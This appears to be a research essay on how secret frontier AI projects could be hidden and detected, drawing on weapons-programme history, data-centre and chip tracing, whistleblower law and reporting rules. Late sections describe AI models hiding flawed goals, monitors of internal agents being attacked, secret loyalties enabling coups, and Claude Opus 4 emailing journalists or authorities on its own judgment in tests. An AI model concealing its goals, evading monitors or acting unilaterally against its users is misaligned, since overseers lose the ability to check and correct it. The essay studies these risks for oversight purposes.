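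Journalists were also investigating, and Tim Weiner won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988 for his articles on the Pentagon's secret budget. The Air Force showed the B-2 to the public that November, when the aircraft was about to begin test flights and could not have stayed hidden much longer. The government had planned to buy 132 of them. After the costs became known and the Cold War ended, it bought about 20 for $44.7 billion, or more than $2 billion each.

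The dispute produced reporting rules that are still law. Under an act of December 1987, the Pentagon has to report to the congressional defence committees every year on its special access programmes, including their expected costs. It also has to notify the committees at least 30 days before starting a new one. If the defence secretary decides that a full report would endanger national security, he can waive it and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. The Pentagon therefore has to tell hardly more legislators about its most sensitive programmes than the eight who knew about stealth.

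Collier considers the rules a good way to balance secrecy and accountability, though he calls the wider system of oversight incomplete. The rules are limited because officials can report only what they know. In April 1990, Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, told Congress that the A-12, a secret stealth aircraft for the Navy, was on track. Within weeks, the contractors admitted to long delays and large overruns, and Cheney cancelled the A-12 the following January. An AI company could mislead the government in the same way about a model that only its engineers understood.

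### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union hid an even more dangerous programme, for biological weapons, for longer. In 1972, it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. Soon afterwards, it secretly expanded its work on them. Much of this work took place at Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its peak, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

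Several things made the programme easier to hide than a bomb factory. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so a civilian factory was a believable cover. Managers could tell many workers that they were developing vaccines or defending the country against foreign attack. The treaty had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union had no independent legislature or free press to ask questions.

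In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from the plant and accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but it couldn't prove this, and some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible. The size of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

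Western governments also kept the secret from their own citizens for a time. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States pressed Moscow privately because they didn't want to harm relations with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. Rival governments sometimes share an interest in keeping the public uninformed, and this could happen with AI if two countries were negotiating over a dangerous system that one of them had built.

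Mistaken beliefs about a rival played a part here too. Soviet leaders assumed that the United States was also breaking the treaty, although President Richard Nixon had publicly ended the American programme in 1969. Openness reassures a rival only if the rival can verify what it is told, and the Soviet Union had no way to check the American claim and little inclination to believe it.

A company or a state could hide an AI project inside a legitimate business, as the Soviet Union hid biological weapons research inside a drug company. The same data centre can answer customers' questions and train a secret model, and the two uses look much alike from outside.

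### How far the comparison with AI holds

All these cases are government weapons programmes, and AI companies differ from them in ways that make secrecy harder. The most obvious difference is that the Manhattan Project took place during a war. Its internal history says that workers kept quiet mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, rather than fear of punishment. The government also censored the press. Reporters today would be much less likely to drop a story at the request of the Speaker of the House.

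Governments have also kept weapons programmes secret in peacetime, including the B-2, the Soviet programme and the British atomic bomb. Clement Attlee's government spent nearly £100 million on the British bomb after 1945 without explaining the cost to Parliament, which heard only a brief statement in 1948 that work on atomic weapons was under way. Churchill was astonished to discover the amount when he returned to office in 1951.

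Customers and investors make a bigger difference. The Manhattan Project had one customer, the US Army, which didn't need anyone else to know what it was getting. More than a billion people now use AI products, and the companies that make them have to keep raising money. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, argues that this makes AI fundamentally unlike the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt could have cancelled the bomb without causing a stock market crash, whereas enormous amounts of private finance now drive AI development. Companies have to tell investors something about their work, which makes total secrecy very difficult. But relying on investors also gives companies a strong reason to hide bad news, since admitting that their best model was unsafe could cost them a great deal of money.

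AI companies also can't rely on an uninformed workforce, as the Manhattan Project did at Oak Ridge. A researcher training a frontier model knows what it is for, and many are willing to speak publicly about the dangers. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help create international tools for slowing AI development. This obstacle to secrecy could shrink if AI systems did most of the research, because a company would then need far fewer people who understood the project and might talk about it.

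A government project would have trouble hiding its costs. Spending $50 billion a year, as OpenAI expects to do on computing in 2026, would take about 5% of an American defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. The Manhattan Project took 0.6% of war spending, and its budget line, "expediting production", would have attracted more attention at roughly eight times that share. A project that used computers the companies already owned would be easier to hide, because the government wouldn't need to pay for new ones.

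Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the bomb was an unusually well-defined problem. Physicists already understood the principles in 1942, and after the first test in July 1945, nobody on the project could doubt that it had succeeded. AI has no agreed test of success. This difference remains, although their claim from about 2019 that no AI project had funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project is no longer true. The lack of a test makes secrecy easier in one way, because a company could honestly say that it hadn't built AGI while using a system that many outsiders would call AGI.

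Rebecca Gibbons makes a different criticism of the comparison with nuclear weapons in her September 2026 article. She describes how AI could harm millions of people after a company releases a model, because criminals or terrorists might use it to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Most critics of secrecy fear that it makes the public less safe, but if release is the main danger, keeping a model secret could make the public safer, although it would not protect people from the company that has the model.

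Gibbons does think the comparison is useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and many Americans are uncomfortable with this. The heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could affect millions of people. Roosevelt's six-member policy group included two elected politicians, whereas the executives who decide what to do with an unreleased AI model are unelected.

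Two other similarities support the argument that AI developers will become more secretive. One is rivalry between states. American officials often describe AI as a race with China, and Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called it "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The Manhattan Project also began with a fear that an enemy might build an atomic bomb first. The other similarity is fear of theft, which is Aschenbrenner's main reason in *Situational Awareness* for expecting a government project. Officials who share this fear will want tighter security, which the Manhattan Project suggests can be better at keeping information from legislators than from spies.

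The American armed forces have developed some AI in secret. Collier gives the example of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to analyse drone video. The Pentagon at first kept the work secret, including plans to use the system to choose targets, and it still classifies many of the system's abilities. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon has requested $58.5 billion for AI and for systems that connect its forces.

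If the Pentagon built a frontier model as a special access programme, it would have to tell at least a few members of Congress, but a company building one with its own money would not. The table compares what federal law requires.

| Project | Who in Congress has to know |
|---|---|
| Atomic weapons during the Second World War | In practice, seven or eight members by 1944 |
| Atomic weapons, 1946–1977 | The 18 members of the Joint Committee |
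| Special access programme | The defence committees, with at least 30 days' notice |
| Special access programme with a waiver | The chair and senior minority member of each defence committee |
| An AI company's internal model | Nobody |

In this respect, a private AI project can be less accountable to Congress than a secret bomber programme. Congress could change that without waiting for an international agreement. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

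The weapons cases are good evidence about what would happen if a government took over or classified AI development. Most legislators would probably know little, and a few would know more but couldn't discuss it with voters. The cases are weaker evidence about companies, none of which has yet had to hide anything as large as Oak Ridge.

### Programmes that nobody discovered

The known secret projects are also a biased sample, because historians can study only those that came to light. The United States revealed the Manhattan Project by using the bomb, and the B-2 would have been hard to hide once it began flying. The full extent of the Soviet biological programme might have stayed hidden much longer if Pasechnik hadn't defected and the Soviet Union hadn't collapsed.

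Studying only the programmes that have been discovered can make secrecy seem shorter-lived than it is. If governments started 100 secret programmes in the same year, and outsiders discovered 5% of those still hidden each year, the average programme would stay secret for 20 years. But after 20 years, outsiders would have found only about 64 programmes, which had stayed secret for about nine years on average. A historian who studied those 64 would conclude that secrets last less than half as long as they really do.

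Another bias works in the opposite direction. If a newspaper exposes a secret project after three months, people soon forget that it was secret. Historians looking for examples of secrecy therefore tend to find projects that stayed secret for longer. Nobody knows how many projects were exposed early, so it isn't clear which bias is larger.

Even the public record of the Manhattan Project remained incomplete for decades. The public learned about Hall's spying in the mid-1990s, when the US government released Soviet messages it had intercepted, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's information office. The FBI had known since the early 1950s but couldn't prosecute him without revealing in court that it had read the messages. Gibson, writing for Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that the role of a fourth spy there, an Army technician named Oscar Seborer, became public only in 2019, after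 historians had studied the project for more than seventy years.

The known cases show that a government can hide a project with 125,000 workers from nearly all of its own legislature. But they are not enough to establish how often such attempts succeed, so they can't be used to estimate the probability that someone will manage to hide the development of transformative AI.

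## How secret projects come to light

A company that trains frontier models can't hide its existence and can hardly hide the size of its data centres. But it can keep a particular model secret for months, along with what the model can do and what executives plan to do with it. The table lists five ways outsiders can find out about a secret project and matches them to the four things a developer can hide: that the project exists, what its system can do, how the developer built it, and how people make decisions about it.

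| Channel | What it mainly reveals | Who tends to learn first |
|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | That a large project exists | Governments, researchers and local residents |
| Supply chains | That a large project exists | Suppliers, lenders and customs officials |
| Insiders | What the system can do, and decisions | Journalists and regulators |
| Spies and intruders | Any of the four | Rival states and companies |
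| Released products | The least that the developer's systems can do | Everyone |

### What satellites can see

A frontier data centre needs a huge building, a large power supply and a cooling system, and most of this equipment is visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what to look for. The main hall is usually the largest building on the site and has a flat, pale roof. Substations are grey concrete lots full of thin steel frames. Backup generators look like long boxes in neat rows, and cooling towers have fans several feet across. A warehouse can be as big, but it has trucks and loading bays around its edges.

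Cooling equipment is a good guide to a data centre's size because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Analysts count the cooling units and estimate how much heat they can remove to work out the site's power use. Epoch AI's version of this method gives 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 megawatts. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, allows about 1.6 kilowatts for each H100 chip, including cooling. At that rate, 300 megawatts would supply roughly 190,000 chips, close to the 200,000 that Colossus had.

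The method's estimates can also be far off. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that a site's real cooling capacity may be double or half the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. Records from electricity companies can narrow the range. Memphis's public utility published the capacity of two substations at Colossus, which let FAS estimate that a third substation of similar size would supply about 150 megawatts. The utility's announcements supported the estimate.

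Images can also help verify what companies say. In April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. But a satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus that spring showed 35 gas turbines, although the company's permits covered only 15. It began removing the extra turbines after the public complained.

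### Why size does not reveal purpose

A satellite image of a data centre can help set a rough upper limit on the compute used in a training run there. If 190,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% utilisation, they would complete about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than Grok 4's training took. But the building would look the same if the chips spent those 100 days answering customers' questions instead.

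Outsiders may not even know who is using a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has the capacity of 199,000 H100s and cost $9 billion, but it lists Google DeepMind as the user with the label "speculative".

Parshall cites research showing that a sufficiently fast electricity meter can distinguish training a model from serving customers, because the two draw power in different patterns. Such a meter would help an inspector check whether a company was training anything at all, but it would not show what the model could do.

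*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that companies would build most of the data centres before AI began to speed up AI research dramatically. The public would therefore see construction years in advance, but no new physical signs when the research sped up.

### How small a hidden data centre could be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Below that, the cooling equipment looks like the kind on hospitals and supermarkets. They acknowledge that the threshold rests on one analysis, in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones.

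FAS is more doubtful that even very large data centres can be found this way, and thinks it may not be feasible from images alone. Part of the disagreement is probably about which task is meant. Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding the right picture among millions, and researchers usually start from permits, news reports or rumours.

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a project competing with the leaders at full scale would need far more chips than a hidden site could plausibly hold. The danger of a hidden project is greater if a new method cuts the compute required, or if the project starts from a stolen model and needs much less training.

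Parshall studied whether a private group could secretly train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in the United States within two years. This would take about 20,000 H100s under generous assumptions, or about 40,000 at 40% utilisation. Even 20,000 chips would continuously draw 32 megawatts, the same power as 26,000 homes use. Only about fifty American industrial sites use power on that scale, and all are in heavily documented industries such as steel and oil refining.

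Spreading the chips over many sites makes each one less conspicuous, but inspectors then need to find only one. If they visit a fraction f of all the places where the chips could be, and the project uses n sites, their chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If there are 100 secret sites, inspecting 3% of the candidate sites gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Parshall estimates that many scenarios would require about 30,000 inspections a year, similar to the number America's workplace safety agency carries out.

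A utility in British Columbia has already found small loads on a large grid. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. But a utility has a commercial reason to look for theft, and it has no such reason to look for a secret AI project that pays its bills. Parshall's inspections also depend on a law that limits AI computing, and no such law exists.

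### Following the chips

A developer also leaves traces when it buys equipment. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, so most chips can be traced from the factory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only 15% of them.

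Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This only weakly limits the size of a secret project, since Anthropic used the equivalent of only about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. But the missing chips are very unlikely to be in one place, and many probably belong to smaller companies that have never attracted attention.

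Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China illegally (Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025). Chip records can show that somebody is assembling a lot of computing power, but they reveal almost nothing about the model it will train.

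### Methods for checking an international agreement

Governments would need to combine such evidence if they agreed to limit AI development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines how governments could detect data centres and training runs that break agreed limits. A training run could do so, for example, by exceeding a compute threshold or lacking a licence. The paper sorts ten detection methods into three groups by whose cooperation each requires.

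| Group | Cooperation required | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | None from the suspected country | Satellite and heat images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| Access-dependent | The suspected country | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Hardware-dependent | Countries that make advanced chips | Chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden uses |

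Governments have long experience with the first group of methods, but Wasil and colleagues think these methods are poor at detecting violations that involve only software. Inspections can reveal more, but the suspected country has to allow them and may find them intrusive. Special chips need further research, and millions of ordinary ones are already in use.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that no method is foolproof and that governments should use several, so that one catches what another misses. If three independent methods each have a 40% chance of finding a secret project within a year, there is a 78% chance that at least one will find it. If the project needs only six months, the chance falls to about 54%. These numbers are invented, since the paper draws on earlier studies and informal interviews with experts and doesn't measure how well any method works.

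Most of the ten methods would reveal only that a project exists or how large it is. Inspections of developers are the main exception, because inspectors could read code, examine safety tests and interview staff to learn what a system can do and how its developer makes decisions.

### Employees who speak out

Employees can already reveal this kind of information, but many have signed agreements not to. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. OpenAI dropped these terms after the news site Vox reported them. Ordinary confidentiality agreements, which protect trade secrets, remain standard across the industry.

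California's SB 53 is the most directly relevant American protection for whistleblowers. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it protects reports to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities, but not to newspapers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

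Other employees in California can use the state's general whistleblower law, but it covers suspected breaches of the law, so it is little help to an engineer who discovers a frightening but legal model. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would extend protection to reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

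If the US government classified a project, employees who spoke to the press could face prosecution. They could lawfully take their concerns to an inspector general or, through the proper procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees.

Wasil and colleagues suggest paying AI whistleblowers, following the example of the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, the investment firm Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement over its misuse of customers' money, and three people who had exposed the misuse later received $83 million between them. An AI scheme would need another source of money if the secret activity broke no law and led to no penalty.

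A whistleblower also has to be believed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that the public would dismiss a researcher's claim that AI is massively speeding up research as more hype. A commenter on the essay thought the whistleblower would need proof, such as the model's research output or a large set of internal messages. Taking such documents is much riskier than giving an interview, and may be illegal.

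### When fewer people know

As AI takes over AI research, fewer people will be able to speak out. The same essay describes a scenario in which a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. The AI workers can't meet a journalist in private, and the company can record everything they write.

A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given month, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of a leak in the first month and is almost certain to have one within six. A group of 30 has a 16% chance over six months. The real difference could be larger, because a company would choose its most loyal staff for the small group, or smaller, because those 30 people would know more than most of the 1,000 and might be more alarmed.

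AI workers may also leak secrets. In tests Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. A developer that wanted secrecy would try to train this behaviour away, but current training methods might not remove it completely.

### A recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port about two days earlier. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives often used the room to discuss OpenAI's technical progress, its systems' capabilities, its strategic decisions and its dealings with the government. A successful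 recording could therefore have exposed all four things a developer can hide.

According to the FBI, OpenAI installed a camera that filmed one of its engineers checking behind the television. Agents arrested the engineer, a Saudi citizen, on October 9. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The company didn't say whether any recordings had left the building.

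Prosecutors have suggested a link to the Saudi state, alleging that the engineer was in contact with the royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The defence says the official is a relative by marriage. On November 6, the engineer pleaded not guilty to the single charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story. The complaint doesn't say why he wanted the recordings.

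Insiders can also steal methods. A grand jury indicted a Google engineer for allegedly taking AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

### An intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through flaws in other companies' software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, Anthropic's internal chat service, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays a Washington Post story. Anthropic said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude.

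Anthropic also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, had blocked the agents the same day, and had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules for outside security testing. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

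Anthropic's strongest defences seem to have protected what a thief would most like to sell. But a company's meeting transcripts and internal messages include discussions of its unreleased models and arguments about warnings. If a start-up's agents could reach some of these records in half a day, a foreign intelligence service with more time and no intention of reporting the flaws could probably learn a lot.

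### Clues in released products

A developer can do at least what its public models can do, and a public model sometimes reveals a secret before the developer announces it. In April 2024, an unidentified chatbot appeared on a website where people compare models, and users quickly noticed that it was unusually good. OpenAI confirmed the following month that it had been testing GPT-4o there.

Outsiders can also look for signs of a hidden model. A small, cheap model that performs far better than expected may have learned from a much stronger, unreleased one. If a company has far more computing power than its customers could be using, it may be running something else. However, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes this second sign as very hard to check, because outsiders would have to know how much computing the public models need and how heavily people use them. Neither sign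 would show how the hidden model works or what the company plans to do with it.

### Why rivals may know more than citizens

A foreign intelligence service has several advantages over a journalist or a legislator. It can pay or threaten its sources and combine stolen messages with satellite images and data on chip sales. It can also act on a report that is only probably true, whereas a newspaper needs evidence it can defend in public. Keeping information from voters therefore takes much less security than keeping it from foreign states. AI Frontiers argues that protecting model weights from those states would take a level of security "never seen before".

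Some security measures hinder whistleblowers more than spies. If a company limits who knows about a model and monitors its staff's computers, spying becomes harder, but whistleblowing may stop almost entirely. Unlike a trained agent, an ordinary employee with doubts about a model doesn't expect surveillance, and has a career and savings to lose in a lawsuit. During the Manhattan Project, Soviet spies got the atomic bomb's design out of Los Alamos while most of Congress did not know the laboratory existed.

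The two incidents of October 2026 are modest evidence that the same could happen with AI. The public knows about them because OpenAI called the FBI and Cathedral wrote a report, but it still doesn't know what OpenAI's executives said in that room or what Anthropic's staff wrote to each other. If a foreign government obtained a recording, it may know more about OpenAI's plans than Congress does.

Both companies also detected at least part of what was happening, so rivals don't always succeed. But the public rarely learns about successful spies, and a government that discovers them may stay silent, as the FBI did for decades about Theodore Hall's spying at Los Alamos. The theft then stays hidden from the public even though the developer's government and its rival both know about it.

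## What secrecy means for public oversight

Oversight of an AI system needs four things: knowledge that the system exists, evidence of what it can do, people who can judge that evidence, and the power to act on their judgement. A leak or a satellite image can alert the public to a secret project, but somebody still has to find out whether the system is dangerous, and stop it if it is. Even three of the four may not be enough. In 1944, Senator Elmer Thomas knew about the atomic bomb, heard the case for it and could vote against its funding, but he couldn't judge the physics. In the autumn of 2026, METR could judge Anthropic's evidence but had no power over the company.

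| What oversight needs | When a company keeps the secret | When a government classifies the project |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the system exists | People know the company but may not know about a particular model | A few officials and legislators know |
| Evidence of what it can do | The company chooses what to release and who may test the model | Officials hold the evidence, and revealing it can be a crime |
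| People who can judge the evidence | Many work outside the company, but few get access | Few outside the project have clearance |
| Power to act | No American regulator has clear authority to stop training or internal use | The president can end the project, and Congress can stop paying for it |

Company secrecy mostly weakens overseers' access to evidence and their power to stop a project. When a state classifies a project, some people do have the power to stop it, but they would lack independent advice, because an outside expert would need a clearance and could not publish a dissenting view.

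### How secrecy could lead to a fatal mistake

Critics of secrecy mainly fear two harms, error and abuse. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project makes the argument about error:

1. A developer secretly builds an AI at least as good as the best human experts. Only a few dozen people have the job of finding out whether they can trust it.
2. An equally small group of executives and White House officials reads their reports and decides which warnings matter.
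3. Some faults in an AI's goals are easy to notice, while others lead the AI to hide the fault. In hurried development that AI itself largely carries out, at least a few hidden faults will probably occur.
4. The group misses one, partly because its members want to believe they haven't taken huge risks, and gives the AI wide access to the company's computers.

Kokotajlo thinks this is the most likely result of secret development. He imagines the group choosing whether to redesign a system so that people can monitor its thoughts. The change would take time and money and make the system less capable, and nobody has yet seen anything alarming in its thoughts. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, because each one might leak.

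He compares the problem with rocketry. SpaceX's engineers can rely on well-understood physical laws and decades of measurements, and their new rockets still blow up. When that happens, they fix the fault and try again. Nobody has comparable laws for how training shapes an AI's goals, and developers may not get a second attempt if an AI hides its faults.

Stix and colleagues add that secret progress could become too fast to check. In their example, algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so a year later a model of the same quality needs a third of the compute. An AI that helps with research raises that factor from three to nine, which means efficiency triples every six months instead of every year. At that pace, while a safety team spends three months examining a model, the company makes as much progress as it used to make in six. METR later estimated a similar speed-up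 at Anthropic.

A small group checking an AI for hidden goals in secret won't necessarily reach the wrong verdict. Thirty people could run a reliable test if somebody invented one, and ten thousand researchers might do no better than thirty if nobody knows how to detect such goals. Secrecy makes a wrong verdict more likely when hidden goals can be detected, but only with difficulty. For example, if each researcher independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing them, a group of 30 has a 0.3% chance of finding them, while a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance.

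There is some evidence that outsiders find faults that insiders miss. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers have also found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened. A weakness in a safeguard is probably much easier to find than a hidden goal, but these cases suggest that more reviewers would help.

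### How insiders could abuse a secret system

The argument about abuse doesn't require anyone to misjudge the AI. It assumes that the AI does what its users want, and that a few insiders want power. Stix and colleagues describe a possible sequence:

1. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may be able to use a version without the usual refusals and write the standing instructions it follows.
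2. The AI improves its successors through better software alone. The company needs no extra chips, so outsiders notice nothing.
3. The AI comes to outperform the best human experts at persuasion, hacking and military planning.
4. The group uses it against the elected government. It might do so gradually, as officials come to depend on the company's advice, or suddenly, in a coup.

Anyone planning a traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or talk. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later buys. A few people could have sole access to an AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.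 A hidden loyalty depends on secrecy, and sole access is much easier to keep if nobody else knows what the AI can do.

In a minor example from February 2025, users discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok 3 had standing instructions to ignore sources accusing Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who runs the company, of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer appeared to confirm this. The instruction was crude, and it came to light quickly because anyone could question Grok. But only employees use an internal model, and an executive could limit access to those who wouldn't object.

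The argument is weakest where it requires the insiders to act outside the data centre. They could take over automated weapons only if the armed forces had many of them, and they would need factories to build their own weapons. They would also need a lead so large that no other company or government had an AI capable of resisting. At the end of 2026, Anthropic's internal models were about two to three months ahead of its public ones. Automated research might widen such a lead, but experiments use a lot of compute, so nobody knows how far a company could get through better software alone.

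A gradual gain in power requires fewer assumptions than a coup. A company with a far better lobbyist, forecaster and hacker than anyone else might win favourable laws and contracts. It might not break the law, which would make its behaviour harder to stop.

Reviewers can catch mistakes even if they work under confidentiality agreements, but preventing abuse requires someone outside the project who knows what the insiders have and is strong enough to resist them, such as a court, a legislature or a rival company. If a government runs the project, the people seeking power may include the officials whose job is to prevent abuse.

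### What the law requires companies to report

Three sets of rules deal most directly with what frontier developers must report. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which closely resembles SB 53 after amendments, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act.

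| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same developers | Signatories that offer a model above 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new released model | A safety framework, and a report with each new released model | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk |
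| What they report on internal use | A summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk | A summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk | How they have used the model and expect to use it, including in building other models |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months | Before a model goes on sale, with later updates |
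| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What stays confidential | The summaries and incident reports | The summaries | The full reports to the AI Office |

SB 53 covers internal use more explicitly than most earlier laws. Charnock and colleagues point out that a large developer's published framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safety measures when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. The RAISE Act has a similar requirement about internal risks.

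However, a framework describes a company's procedures, and it doesn't have to name an unreleased model or give its test results. SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the company makes it available to others. If a company kept a model for its own research, the public might see only the framework, while state officials received a confidential summary of the company's conclusions about the risks. California's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries, so a journalist can't use it to get them.

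Developers may also cut trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they have to tell readers what kind of information they cut and why. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on safety incidents, but it will include only anonymous, combined information.

The definition of an incident leaves another gap. Under SB 53, developers have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the rule excludes deception in tests that the developer designed to provoke it, so companies may not have to report some of the deception that Anthropic and OpenAI employees have described in internal tests.

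Europe's rules are less clear about models that never go on sale. Stix and colleagues argue that the AI Act could be read to cover them, because it applies when a company puts a system into service for its "own use". But an explanatory passage in the Act excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights aren't affected. Writing the code for the next public product might count as essential, but a model that only runs experiments might still be excluded.

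Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spends on compute every 13 minutes. SB 53 lets the state punish a company for failing to report or for making false statements, but it doesn't let officials stop a dangerous project that the company has reported correctly.

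### What investigators and shareholders can learn

American agencies can also demand information under older laws. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

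The FTC can subpoena documents that a company would never volunteer, such as a record of executives arguing about a warning. But it generally keeps those documents confidential while it investigates. Its authority also depends on whether the company has treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. A company that used a dangerous model only for its own research, and made no misleading claims about it, might have done neither.

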